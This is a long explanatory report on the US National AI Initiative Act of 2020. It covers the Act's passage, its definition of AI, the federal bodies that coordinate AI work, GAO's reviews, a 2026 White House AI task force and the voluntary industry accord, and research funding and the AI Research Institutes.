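# The US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the federal coordination of AI research, standards and sector regulation

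## What is the National AI Initiative Act, and how did it become law?

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the Act) is the United States law that coordinates federal work on AI research, education and technical standards. Congress enacted it on January 1, 2021, as Division E of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2021, Public Law 116-283. The Act requires the President to run a government-wide program, the National AI Initiative (the Initiative), which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) leads. A legal commentary from that month, Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021), rightly called the defense law's AI provisions the most substantial federal legislation on AI to date. The Act governs the federal government's own activities and puts no obligations on the companies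 that build AI.

### Statutes, orders, rules and guidance

US policy on AI is set out in documents that differ widely in legal force. A statute is an act of Congress and stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a President's instruction to executive branch officials to take or stop some action (Ballotpedia, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025). It cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld, and the next President can revoke it without Congress. An agency rule binds private companies, but the agency needs authority from a statute to issue one and must usually publish a draft for public comment first. Voluntary guidance is not binding, although customers, insurers and courts sometimes treat it as a measure of reasonable care.

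Congress also funds programs in two steps. An authorization permits spending up to a stated sum, and an appropriation, normally a separate law, provides the money. The Act is an authorizing law. In the full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), sums for the science agencies are "authorized to be appropriated", and the program of research institutes is "subject to the availability of funds".

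### From executive order to bill

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on February 11, 2019. The order, in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), launched an "American AI Initiative" with five principles. The government was to:

- drive technical breakthroughs;
- develop standards and lower barriers to testing and deployment;
- train workers;
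- protect civil liberties and public trust;
- open foreign markets to US firms while keeping critical technology from rivals.

The Select Committee on AI, an interagency body founded the year before, became responsible for coordination, and agencies that fund research had to treat AI as a priority in their budgets.

Section 6 of the order dealt with regulation. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agency budgets and rules, 180 days to issue a memorandum on how agencies should approach AI in the industries they oversee. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to send OMB their plans for following it.

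The order provided no new money. Its closing section made everything in it subject to available appropriations and gave outsiders no right to enforce it in court. These limits are standard, and Executive Order 14179 (White House, 2025), issued six years later, ends with the same two clauses. A lasting program with specified funding required a statute.

Senators Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Brian Schatz made the first attempt at such a law in May 2019 with S. 1558, available as Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019). The bill began by stating that several interagency committees were already working on related AI tasks and that their reporting lines needed simplifying. It proposed a single coordination office, an interagency committee and an outside advisory panel on which industry could hold at most half the seats, a cap that the National AI Initiative Act does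 not contain. *Senators Propose $2 Billion Investment in Artificial Intelligence*, from the mechanical engineers' society ASME, gave the cost as $2 billion over five years and the goal as keeping the US ahead of competitors such as China. The bill never left the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019).

The version that succeeded began in the House as H.R. 6216. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the Science Committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, its senior Republican, introduced it on March 12, 2020, with two more members from each party.

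### The problem its sponsors saw

The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), the bill as introduced, opens with nine findings, which are the best evidence of what its sponsors thought was wrong. The federal government, they wrote, "lacks clear understanding" of what AI can do and how it might affect the economy, national security and work. They also wrote that researchers in universities, federal laboratories and much of industry had too little access to good data, computing power and realistic test environments, and that nobody had adequate standards or benchmarks for judging a system before or after its release. In their view, federal funding was too weak to support large collaborations across disciplines, and the education system was failing to keep AI researchers or to support enough teachers.

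Concern about the country's international position motivated the bill. In House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Introduce National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), Lucas said the US would lose its "narrow global advantage" without a broad national strategy. Johnson put more weight on how the technology developed. When the House approved the final text that December, the two said jointly in the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage* (2020) that progress need not come "at the expense of safety, security, fairness, or transparency", and that building such values into technology was central to competitiveness.

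The sponsors saw a shortage of knowledge, resources and measurement, and wrote the bill to supply them. None of its nine findings was that companies were releasing dangerous products or that an agency lacked the power to stop them. Industry had reason to like the bill. House Science Committee Democrats' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* includes an endorsement from IBM, which praised the plan for a risk assessment framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department.

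### Into the defense bill, and past a veto

H.R. 6216 got no further as a standalone bill than its Senate predecessor. LegiScan's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) records that it "died in committee". Its text survived because Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, offered it as an amendment while the House Armed Services Committee was working on the annual defense authorization bill. Congress had passed such a bill for 60 years in a row, so members often attach measures to it that might never get floor time otherwise.

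The House text of July 20, 2020, in the Congressional Record's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020), describes a law in "four divisions" but lists five, because the AI Act had been added as the fifth. The House passed the bill the next day. During the floor debate, members also added an AI center at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and ocean agency, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020).

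The Senate's defense bill had no equivalent, and it was unclear whether the AI text would survive when negotiators merged the two chambers' bills. It survived with modest changes, according to the Computing Research Association's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020). *Landmark artificial intelligence legislation should become law* (2020), a commentary from the Washington security think tank CNAS, reports that nearly 20 congressional committees had to agree to the text.

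Before enactment, Congress dropped the House bill's findings and one of its stated purposes, to maximize the benefits of AI for all Americans. The House bill had already given the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence seats on the interagency committee, and the Act added the coordination of civilian, military and intelligence AI research as a purpose. The Act also replaced the government report on computing needs that the House bill had called for with a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), shared computing and data for researchers. In its *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) claims a leading role in that provision. The phrase "voluntary standards" was dropped from the list of Initiative activities but remains in the part of the Act on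 NIST. That is a narrower change than the Computing Research Association described when it noted that the language was gone and guessed that senators were planning their own standards bill.

President Trump vetoed the whole defense bill on December 23, 2020. In his veto message, printed in the Congressional Record (2020), he objected mainly that Congress had not repealed Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He also objected to the renaming of military bases, limits on troop withdrawals and on emergency military construction, and a provision on 5G networks, but he did not mention AI. The House overrode the veto on December 28 by 322 votes to 87, and the Senate followed on January 1, 2021, by 81 to 13, both well above the required two-thirds. SpaceNews reported that this was the first time Congress had overridden a Trump veto.

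Members were voting on a $740 billion defense law, so those margins are little evidence of what they thought of its AI division. Trump clearly did not object to that division. Within days his administration set up the National AI Initiative Office that the Act required, and the archived Trump White House website describes the Act as writing the 2019 order's main lines of effort into law.

### Purposes and structure

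The Act now forms most of chapter 119 in title 15 of the federal code, the United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). It gives the Initiative four purposes:

1. to keep the United States in the lead in AI research and development;
2. to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, in government and in business;
3. to prepare present and future workers for AI in every part of the economy;
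4. to coordinate AI research among civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so that each learns from the others.

The term "trustworthy" is important here, but it is not among the eleven terms that the Act defines. Congress instead required NIST to include common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, such as safety, privacy and fairness, in its voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

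The Act has five titles, numbered LI to LV because they continue the defense law's own sequence.

| Title | Subject | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| LI | Coordination | The Initiative and its office, an interagency committee, an outside advisory committee, a workforce study, the NAIRR task force |
| LII | Research institutes | Five-year, renewable awards for a national network of AI institutes |
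| LIII | Commerce Department | NIST's work on standards and its voluntary risk framework; NOAA's AI center |
| LIV | National Science Foundation (NSF) | Research grants, education programs, faculty fellowships |
| LV | Energy Department | A research program and computing facilities at the national laboratories |

### What counts as AI

Drafters had tried several definitions before this one. The 2019 order defined artificial intelligence as the "full extent of Federal investments in AI", which describes a budget rather than a technology. S. 1558 offered five alternative tests, including whether a system was "designed to think or act like a human". Congress enacted the plainer wording of H.R. 6216 unchanged.

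The Act defines AI as a "machine-based system" that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for "a given set of human-defined objectives". Such a system takes in data from machines and people to perceive its surroundings, turns those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and uses the model to "formulate options for information or action". A program that scores loan applications fits this definition. The lender sets the objective of predicting default, the applicant's file is the input, the model comes from past loans, and the resulting recommendation affects whether the applicant gets credit.

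The definition is broad, with no threshold of computing power, capability or risk. A spam filter meets it, and so does a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The edges are less clear:

- **Generated content.** The list of outputs does not mention text or images. A chatbot's essay qualifies only if one counts each successive word as a prediction, or the essay as an option "for information".
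- **Hand-written rules.** Machine learning has its own entry in the Act as one "application" of AI, so AI must be the wider class. Whether a program of fixed rules belongs in it depends on how strictly one reads the sentence about building models.
- **Goals.** An AI agent that picks its own intermediate steps is still serving an objective that a person gave it. A system pursuing an aim that nobody chose would fit the wording badly.

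The first sentence of the definition closely follows one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019. The OECD revised its version in 2023 to mention content and allow for implicit objectives. Congress appears not to have changed its own definition, since the copy of the code at Counsel Stack lists only the original enactment as the section's source.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on safe and trustworthy AI, adopted the Act's definition of AI by cross-reference. So did President Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, on removing barriers to American AI leadership, although the two orders had opposite aims. Trump later described the Biden policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and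 Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists Order 14110 as defunct.

A loose definition of AI does little harm in a funding law, since at worst an agency gives a grant to a project that some people would not call AI. It matters more in a document that imposes duties, because the definition determines who has to comply. Order 14110, for example, added a much narrower term, "dual-use foundation model", for the developers it required to submit safety reports.

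### What the Act leaves out

The Act sets no duties for private AI developers, contains no licensing scheme or penalties, and creates no new regulator. Companies encounter it as grant applicants, research partners, members of the advisory committee or voluntary users of NIST's guidance. The Act treats regulation mainly as a subject for discussion. The advisory committee may make recommendations on thirteen subjects, including the oversight of AI by "regulatory and nonregulatory approaches".

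The first Trump administration described the Act as its 2019 executive order turned into law, which is true of the order's provisions on research, data and computing, standards, workforce and cooperation with allies. Congress did not enact Section 6 of the order, which addressed regulators, so White House direction of those agencies still depends on orders and memoranda that each President can rewrite.

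The Initiative terminates ten years after January 1, 2021, unless Congress extends it. The yearly sums that the Act authorizes for research end sooner, with fiscal year 2025. Congress wrote NIST's AI duties into the agency's own governing statute, outside the chapter on the Initiative, and gave them no expiry date.

Binding federal rules for AI therefore come from older laws, most of which do not mention AI. Under this sectoral approach, the agency already responsible for a field regulates the AI used in it, so bank supervisors deal with a lender's credit model and the Food and Drug Administration with diagnostic software. The European Union's AI Act instead takes a horizontal approach, with one set of AI rules across all fields of use. People often confuse sectoral regulation with market-led governance, which means relying on competition, liability and voluntary commitments before writing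 new binding rules. A country could leave AI to its existing agencies and still have them regulate early and strictly. US policy has mostly combined sectoral regulation with a preference for waiting before writing new binding rules.

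## Who coordinates federal AI work?

Three standing bodies coordinate federal AI work under the Act: an office in the White House, a committee of agencies and a panel of outside experts. They can bring people together, collect information and publish advice, but have no power over any agency's budget or rules. In October 2026 President Trump created a temporary task force outside this structure to deal with the companies that build the most advanced AI.

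### The three bodies

The United States Code sets out who appoints each body and what it owes to whom.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who sits on it | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative Office | The OSTP director names its director | Staff, including people on loan from agencies | Support for the two committees, public outreach |
| Interagency committee (the Select Committee on AI) | The OSTP director, through the National Science and Technology Council | Agencies that OSTP and the agency's own head agree to include | A strategic plan by January 1, 2023, updated at least every three years; a joint budget proposal and a report to Congress each year |
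| NAIAC | The Secretary of Commerce | Experts from universities, companies, nonprofits and federal laboratories | A report by January 1, 2022, then at least one every three years |

The Act also created a temporary task force to plan the NAIRR.

The Initiative Office gives the two committees technical and administrative help. It is also the government's point of contact on AI for agencies, companies, universities, nonprofits and state governments, and it must consult the public, including civil rights and disability rights groups. Congress told the office to have "sufficient staff" but set no number, and the section creating the office authorizes no money. OSTP sends Congress a yearly estimate of what the office needs and a summary of what each agency has agreed to contribute, so the office's size depends partly on those contributions.

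The Act let OSTP's director "establish or designate" an interagency committee. The Select Committee on AI, which the White House had founded in May 2018, fills that role. OSTP's director co-chairs it with an official from the Commerce Department, NSF or the Energy Department, which take turns each year. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this arrangement in the Act's own terms.

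The committee's strategic plan must set goals, priorities and metrics for federal AI work on seven subjects:

- areas of research that need federal leadership and money;
- long-term funding for work that crosses disciplines;
- ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security and bias questions;
- data sets for research;
- computing facilities;
- education and training;
- the network of AI research institutes.

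Each year the committee then proposes a coordinated budget to OMB, meant to keep the balance of spending in line with those goals. It must also report to 15 committees of Congress within 90 days of the President's budget request. The report covers two years of spending on the Initiative and breaks it down for six departments and agencies, including Defense and Agriculture.

NAIAC is supposed to assess how well the Initiative is working. Six of the 13 matters on which it advises concern the Initiative itself, including whether the strategic plan is helping and how far agencies have met the interagency committee's metrics. The other seven are broader. One is the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", a loosely defined term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Another is accountability, which covers who is responsible when an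 AI system violates an existing law.

NAIAC's chair must also set up a subcommittee on law enforcement. It advises the President directly on bias, data security, ways to adopt AI while limiting abuse, and legal standards for privacy and civil rights. The Act requires its advice on bias to address whether government use of facial recognition needs more oversight or limits.

Federal advisory committees ordinarily expire after two years unless the government renews them, but the Act exempts NAIAC from that rule. The committee could still become inactive, because the Act sets no number of members, length of term or minimum number of meetings. A Commerce Secretary who lost interest could leave seats empty.

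### Powers to convene

The Select Committee's views on AI spending don't bind agencies, OMB or Congress. If the committee found that NSF and the Energy Department were paying for nearly identical data sets, and concluded that one of them should stop, it could write this into the strategic plan and reflect it in the joint budget it proposes to OMB. NSF could still ask for the money in its own budget request. OMB could accept or cut that request, and Congress could restore whatever OMB had cut.

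The Act names only the co-chairs' agencies as members, and every other agency joins by agreement between its head and OSTP's director. One of the Initiative's four purposes is to coordinate the intelligence agencies' AI research with civilian and military work, but the Act bars anyone working on the Initiative from directing or interfering with an intelligence activity, or from changing how information is classified.

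These arrangements barely cover regulation. The Select Committee's duties cover research, demonstration projects, education and training. If a bank supervisor and a consumer protection agency disagreed about how to treat AI credit models, the committee would not be responsible for settling the dispute. NAIAC can only advise the President and the Initiative Office on regulation. OMB has much more leverage over agencies because it reviews their budgets and draft rules.

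There is a reasonable case for such a weak design. Agencies spend money and write rules under their own statutes, and Congress funds NSF and the Energy Department through separate appropriations bills. Congress would have had to rewrite those arrangements to create a central office that could overrule the agencies. Convening agencies also costs little and can work well when they already want the same thing, such as shared data or common research priorities, though it works much less well when one of them has to give something up.

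### From launch to 2026

The Initiative Office opened within days of the Act becoming law, but according to GAO, NAIAC was not established until April 2022, after its first report was due. The committee published that report in May 2023, 16 months late.

The strategic plan was also late, though by less. The government had published editions in 2016 and 2019, before the Act required one. The first edition after the Act came out in May 2023, about five months past the deadline. In April 2025 the Trump administration asked for public comments on a new edition, and its AI Action Plan that July described it as forthcoming. Under the three-year rule, an update was due by May 2026. It is unclear whether the government has published one.

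Much of the other work depends on the plan. The joint budget is supposed to serve its goals, and NAIAC is supposed to measure progress against its metrics. If no new edition has appeared, the latest official goals date from the Biden administration, whose main AI order Trump revoked in January 2025. Agencies would then have to take their research priorities from White House documents that were written in response to executive orders and lack the metrics the Act calls for.

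Staffing and meetings are harder to trace. GAO's September 2025 review lists the Initiative Office, the Select Committee and NAIAC among the government's current AI bodies, but its descriptions of them include no headcounts or meeting dates. Being listed is weak evidence that a body was active in 2025, and it doesn't show whether the body was active in late 2026.

### GAO's counts

GAO set out in that review to describe who must do what about AI across the federal government. Its staff read five laws, six executive orders and three OMB documents, and kept only requirements that were still current and that applied, or had implications, across the government. As of July 2025 they found 94. They also found ten executive branch groups with an oversight or advisory role:

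| Group | Origin, according to GAO |
|---|---|
| OSTP | Statute, 1976 |
| National Science and Technology Council | Executive order, 1993 |
| Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI | Committee of that council, 2016 |
| Select Committee on AI | White House, 2018 |
| Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise | National Science and Technology Council, 2018 |
| AI research and development working group | Federal computing research program under OSTP, 2018 |
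| AI Center of Excellence, General Services Administration | Fall 2019, later covered by statute |
| Initiative Office | The Act, 2021 |
| NAIAC | The Act, 2022 |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) | Re-established in 2025 |

Seven of the ten bodies existed before the Act. The failed 2019 Senate bill called for simpler reporting lines, but Congress gave one of the existing committees a statutory role and added two more bodies. The list omits the council of chief AI officers, which OMB chairs to coordinate agencies' own use of AI.

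Several of the ten groups are layers of one structure. The working group handles research programs across 32 participating agencies, the subcommittee carries out the Select Committee's decisions, and the council sits above them. Some groups' stated roles still overlap. GAO describes both the Select Committee and the working group as coordinating federal AI research, and both NAIAC and PCAST advise the President from outside government.

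GAO's count of 94 requirements is a poor measure of the burden on agencies, because the requirements vary so much in size. GAO counts the whole Initiative, with its eight kinds of activity, as one requirement with no due date. It counts a training program for federal staff who buy or manage AI as three, because OMB must create the program, update it, and measure who takes part. The total also depends on who is President. Biden's 2023 order alone contained more than 100 requirements, none of which remained by the time GAO counted.

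In its earlier review, from December 2023, GAO checked whether agencies had met the requirements set by law and executive orders. Agencies had by then listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but some of the inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. OMB had not issued the required guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, so agencies could not write the plans that were supposed to follow it. This is the clearest coordination failure in either review, because a delay at one office held up work across the government.

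GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten agencies agreed with theirs, three agreed in part, four took no position, and two each rejected one recommendation. By July 2025, 19 months later, OMB, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Transportation had carried out four of the 35 between them, and the other 16 agencies had carried out none.

Four out of 35 is a poor result, but it mostly measures whether agencies completed inventories, plans and guidance for their own use of AI. It does not show whether NSF and the Energy Department plan their research together, or whether two agencies are paying for the same work. Every recommendation also has equal weight in the count, and one that is nearly finished counts the same as one not yet started. Changing instructions may have caused some of the delay. OMB issued new memoranda on AI in March and September 2024 and replaced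 both in April 2025.

The yearly spending reports that the Act requires would provide better evidence. Comparing several years of reports with the strategic plan could show whether money had moved toward the shared goals or whether each agency had simply kept funding its own. GAO's 2025 review described roles but did not assess performance. OMB and OSTP, the offices in charge, both declined to meet with GAO staff, although OSTP sent written comments.

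### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced on social media the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. Five days before the announcement, he had signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An executive order cannot amend a statute, so the Act and the bodies it created keep their names.

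Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). After its first official meeting, on October 15, the leaders divided the work, as Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes:

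- **Jay Clayton** runs a working group with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, on a voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies.
- **Emil Michael**, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads a committee on reporting and response. He is to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safety limits.
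- **Scott Kupor**, director of the Office of Personnel Management, leads a committee on critical infrastructure.
- **Andrew Ferguson**, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), leads a committee on law enforcement and responsibility.

Questions about jobs and the economy go to the Labor Department.

The group adopted its charter at the same meeting, starting a 120-day term that ends on February 12, 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". According to Reuters, David Sacks, who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, will lead the study.

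The task force gave the work to PCAST, although Congress had created NAIAC for the subject and the Act already gives it the job of advising the President on safety, security and legal accountability in AI. PCAST rests on Executive Order 14177, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The President can therefore reshape or abolish it on his own. The choice does not prove that NAIAC has stopped working, but it suggests that the White House does not regard NAIAC as the main source of outside advice on AI.

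OSTP has a smaller part in the task force than in the Act's structure. None of the task force's four leaders comes from OSTP, or from Commerce, NSF or the Energy Department, the three agencies that take turns co-chairing the Select Committee. OSTP has an indirect link to the task force, though, through PCAST, which the President's science assistant co-chairs. The membership fits the task force's purpose, which is mainly security and relations with companies, whereas the Select Committee's is research. Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the task force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

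The task force has more practical influence than the Act's bodies because its leaders run powerful agencies and have direct access to the President. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing by AI companies, so enforcement would rely on laws those agencies already apply. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but it quotes a statement in which the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of problems, weak fixes or a failure to take responsibility.

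Most of the task force's visible work so far concerns the accord, which six companies signed on September 29. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. On December 3 the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

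Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But the task force will have little time to check, because its term ends only weeks after the January deadlines. Unless Trump extends that term, another office will have to take over the accord. None of the bodies in the Act could compel a company to comply, and the Act doesn't assign any of them to supervise companies.

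## What research did the Act authorize, and was it funded?

The Act authorized about $6.3 billion for AI research, education and standards over fiscal years 2021 to 2025, three-quarters of it for NSF. Congress funded this work only in part. Government figures for 2023 to 2025 show that NSF and NIST had less money for AI research each year than the Act authorized. The Energy Department had more in 2024 and 2025, though some of its increase may come from counting more kinds of work as AI research. The authorizations have expired, and the main new federal program for AI research, the Genesis Mission, is based on an executive order.

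### The sums and the programs

The United States Code lists the yearly authorizations for NSF, the Energy Department and NOAA. NIST's are in section 5301 of the Act, which AGORA reproduces. The Act became law three months into fiscal 2021, because a federal fiscal year starts in October and is named for the year in which it ends.

| Authorized, $ millions | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Five years |
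|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 868.00 | 911.40 | 956.97 | 1,004.82 | 1,055.06 | 4,796.25 |
| Energy Department | 200.00 | 214.00 | 228.98 | 245.00 | 262.16 | 1,150.14 |
| NIST | 64.00 | 70.40 | 77.44 | 85.18 | 93.70 | 390.72 |
| NOAA center | 10.00 | – | – | – | – | 10.00 |
| Total | 1,142.00 | 1,195.80 | 1,263.39 | 1,335.00 | 1,410.92 | 6,347.11 |

The authorized amounts grow by about 5 percent a year for NSF, 7 percent for the Department of Energy and 10 percent for NIST. The same chapter of the U.S. Code includes a program that uses AI to study veterans' health, but Congress created that program five days earlier, in the Energy Act of 2020. Counting it would overstate the Act's authorizations by $102 million.

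**NSF** has the broadest task. It must fund research on AI itself, including what makes a system trustworthy, and on using AI for science and social problems. It must also support AI teaching from primary school to postdoctoral training. Several of the Act's provisions address the shortage of teachers and researchers that the bill's sponsors described. One program pays up to three years of salary for newly hired AI faculty, but only at minority-serving institutions, doctoral universities with a high level of research, and universities in states that win little federal research money. Another lets ethicists, lawyers and social scientists spend up to a year learning about AI and starting joint projects. Congress also ordered a five-year trial of faster grants, with short proposals and internal review, and made AI the trial's first topic. The trial period ended on January 1, 2026, after which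 NSF's director could continue the grants.

**The Energy Department** must run an AI research program across all its offices. The topics include large simulations, computer hardware designed for AI, control systems, and methods for explaining a model's output or detecting bias in it. The department must also give AI researchers access to its national laboratories' computers, which include some of the world's most powerful, and upgrade them where necessary. Companies, universities and laboratories can apply for the department's awards.

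**NOAA** must set up a center to coordinate AI across the agency, train its staff and prepare its weather and ocean data for use in AI models. Congress authorized $10 million for the center in fiscal 2021 and nothing for later years. NOAA reported about $14 million of AI research in 2024, so the work continued at a small scale, but that figure covers the whole agency and does not show the center's share.

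NSF and the Energy Department also had to send Congress options for requiring an ethics or risk statement in some or all research applications. The Act did not make them adopt such a requirement.

### What the agencies received

The funding an agency receives can differ from the amount the Act authorized. For 2025, the Act authorized $93.7 million for NIST's AI research and the Biden administration requested $94.8 million, but NIST received an estimated $55.5 million.

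The request comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), and the estimate comes from the next edition, the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). These supplements contain the yearly spending report that the Act requires. NITRD, the federal program that has coordinated computing research since 1991, collects the figures from each agency. The table compares NITRD's AI totals with the Act's authorizations.

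| AI research, $ millions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (estimated) | 2026 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 773.0 of 957.0 authorized | 824.9 of 1,004.8 | 890.1 of 1,055.1 | 516.7 |
| Energy Department | 178.6 of 229.0 authorized | 407.5 of 245.0 | 560.2 of 262.2 | 448.6 |
| NIST | 35.0 of 77.4 authorized | 52.2 of 85.2 | 55.5 of 93.7 | 54.1 |
| All reporting agencies | 3,121.9 | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

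The Energy row leaves out the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons agency, because it reports separately. The 2023 column leaves out one-off supplemental funds, while the 2024 and 2025 columns include them.

NSF received 81 to 84 percent of its authorized sum in these three years, and NIST received 45 to 61 percent. The Department of Energy received 78 percent in 2023 and more than 200 percent in 2025. These percentages are approximate.

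It is difficult to decide what counts as AI research. NITRD splits it into "core" work, whose main subject is AI, and a "crosscut", the AI share of projects whose main subject is something else. Work on a new machine learning method is core, while a robotics project belongs to the crosscut, and the agency has to decide how much of it to count as AI. In 2025 the crosscut made up 44 percent of the government-wide total, and more than half of the crosscut came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), for which the Act authorizes no money.

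The figures also change between editions. In November 2024 the National Science and Technology Council put NSF's AI research for 2024 at $602.6 million, based on enacted appropriations. Eighteen months later it gave $824.9 million for the same year. Supplemental money explains only a small part of the difference. The Energy Department's 2024 figure rose from $183 million to $407.5 million, partly because the later edition added AI work in cybersecurity and supercomputing. NIST's figure barely changed, from $51.7 million to $52.2 million.

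NIST's shortfall is the most certain, since it appears in both editions. NSF also fell short in 2024, by 18 percent in one edition and 40 percent in the other. The Department of Energy's figure is below the authorized $245 million in the earlier edition but far above it in the later one.

NITRD's report for fiscal 2023 added defense agencies to the AI totals for the first time, but the headline request of $1.8 billion for that year still excluded them. The $3.3 billion requested for 2025 included them, so not all of the increase is growth.

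The totals don't separate out money that agencies received because of the Act. NSF had funded AI research for decades before 2021 and would have continued without the Act. The "actual" figures also record budget authority, which is permission to commit money, and an agency may commit or pay out less than that.

### The proposed cut for 2026

President Trump's budget request for 2026 would have cut federal funding for AI research by a third from the 2025 estimate, and NSF's portion by 42 percent. The National Science and Technology Council attributes the fall in funding across computing research partly to efficiency savings. It also notes that in priority fields, agencies' final figures tend to exceed the President's request because the agencies receive and fund more proposals than planned.

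The second explanation is somewhat persuasive. The requested total fell from $3.3 billion for 2025 to $2.8 billion for 2026, about 15 percent, and NSF's request fell by 25 percent. That is still a large cut for a technology the administration calls a national priority. If the later edition counts more kinds of work as AI, the true reduction was larger.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* found that Congress gave all five agencies it examined more for 2026 than the President had requested. The 2026 column in the table shows the President's request, so it is a poor guide to what agencies received. In 2025, Congress had kept research funding at the previous year's level through a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends existing budgets.

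The Act required the supplement within 90 days of the President's budget request, which reached Congress on May 2, 2025, so it was due at the end of July. The council published it in May 2026, seven months after the fiscal year had begun and too late to help Congress set that year's budget.

The funding authorizations ended in 2025, but the programs remain in law, and Congress often appropriates money for programs whose authorizations have lapsed. The lapse does mean that supporters of AI research can no longer cite a sum in statute when an agency's budget falls short.

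### The AI Research Institutes

The Act's most distinctive research program is a network of AI Research Institutes. Each Institute is a partnership of universities and other organizations that receives one large award, instead of the usual small grants to separate researchers. The program was a response to the sponsors' finding that federal funding was too weak to support large collaborations.

Each Institute must focus on either an economic or social sector, such as health, farming or energy, or a problem common to many uses of AI, such as trustworthiness. An Institute that focuses on a sector must also address the ethical, safety and security effects of AI there. Every Institute must bring together public and private partners, involve several institutions, and train students and workers. Awards last five years, and an Institute can apply for further five-year periods. Peer reviewers assess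 the applications, and agencies must avoid funding Institutes that needlessly duplicate one another.

NSF and NOAA, for example, support an Institute on trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceans. Its researchers develop methods for predicting dangerous weather and ocean conditions, and it trains students to work in both AI and environmental science.

NSF had started the program before Congress wrote it into law, announcing the first seven Institutes in August 2020. By May 2023 there were 25, and NSF has added more since. According to NITRD, NSF and its partner agencies put $118.5 million into the Institutes in 2023, or roughly $4.7 million each. The enacted figure for 2024 was $69 million, and the administration requested $72.3 million for 2025.

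Most of the drop after 2023 came from the Agriculture Department, whose contribution fell from $40 million to $8 million. This may be a matter of timing, since an agency that pays for several years of an award at once will show a high figure in one year and a low one in the next. Even in their best year, the Institutes received less than 4 percent of reported federal AI research money.

There is much less evidence on results than on cost. The budget reports describe what the Institutes do, but they don't compare the Institutes' output with what the same money would have produced as ordinary grants. The 2026 edition has no table of Institute budgets and refers readers to NSF's website. The Act's main check is renewal after five years, when reviewers can end support for a weak Institute. The earliest Institutes reached that point in 2025. A renewal shows that reviewers found the work worth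 continuing, but it doesn't establish that large Institutes are the best use of the money.

### The National AI Research Resource

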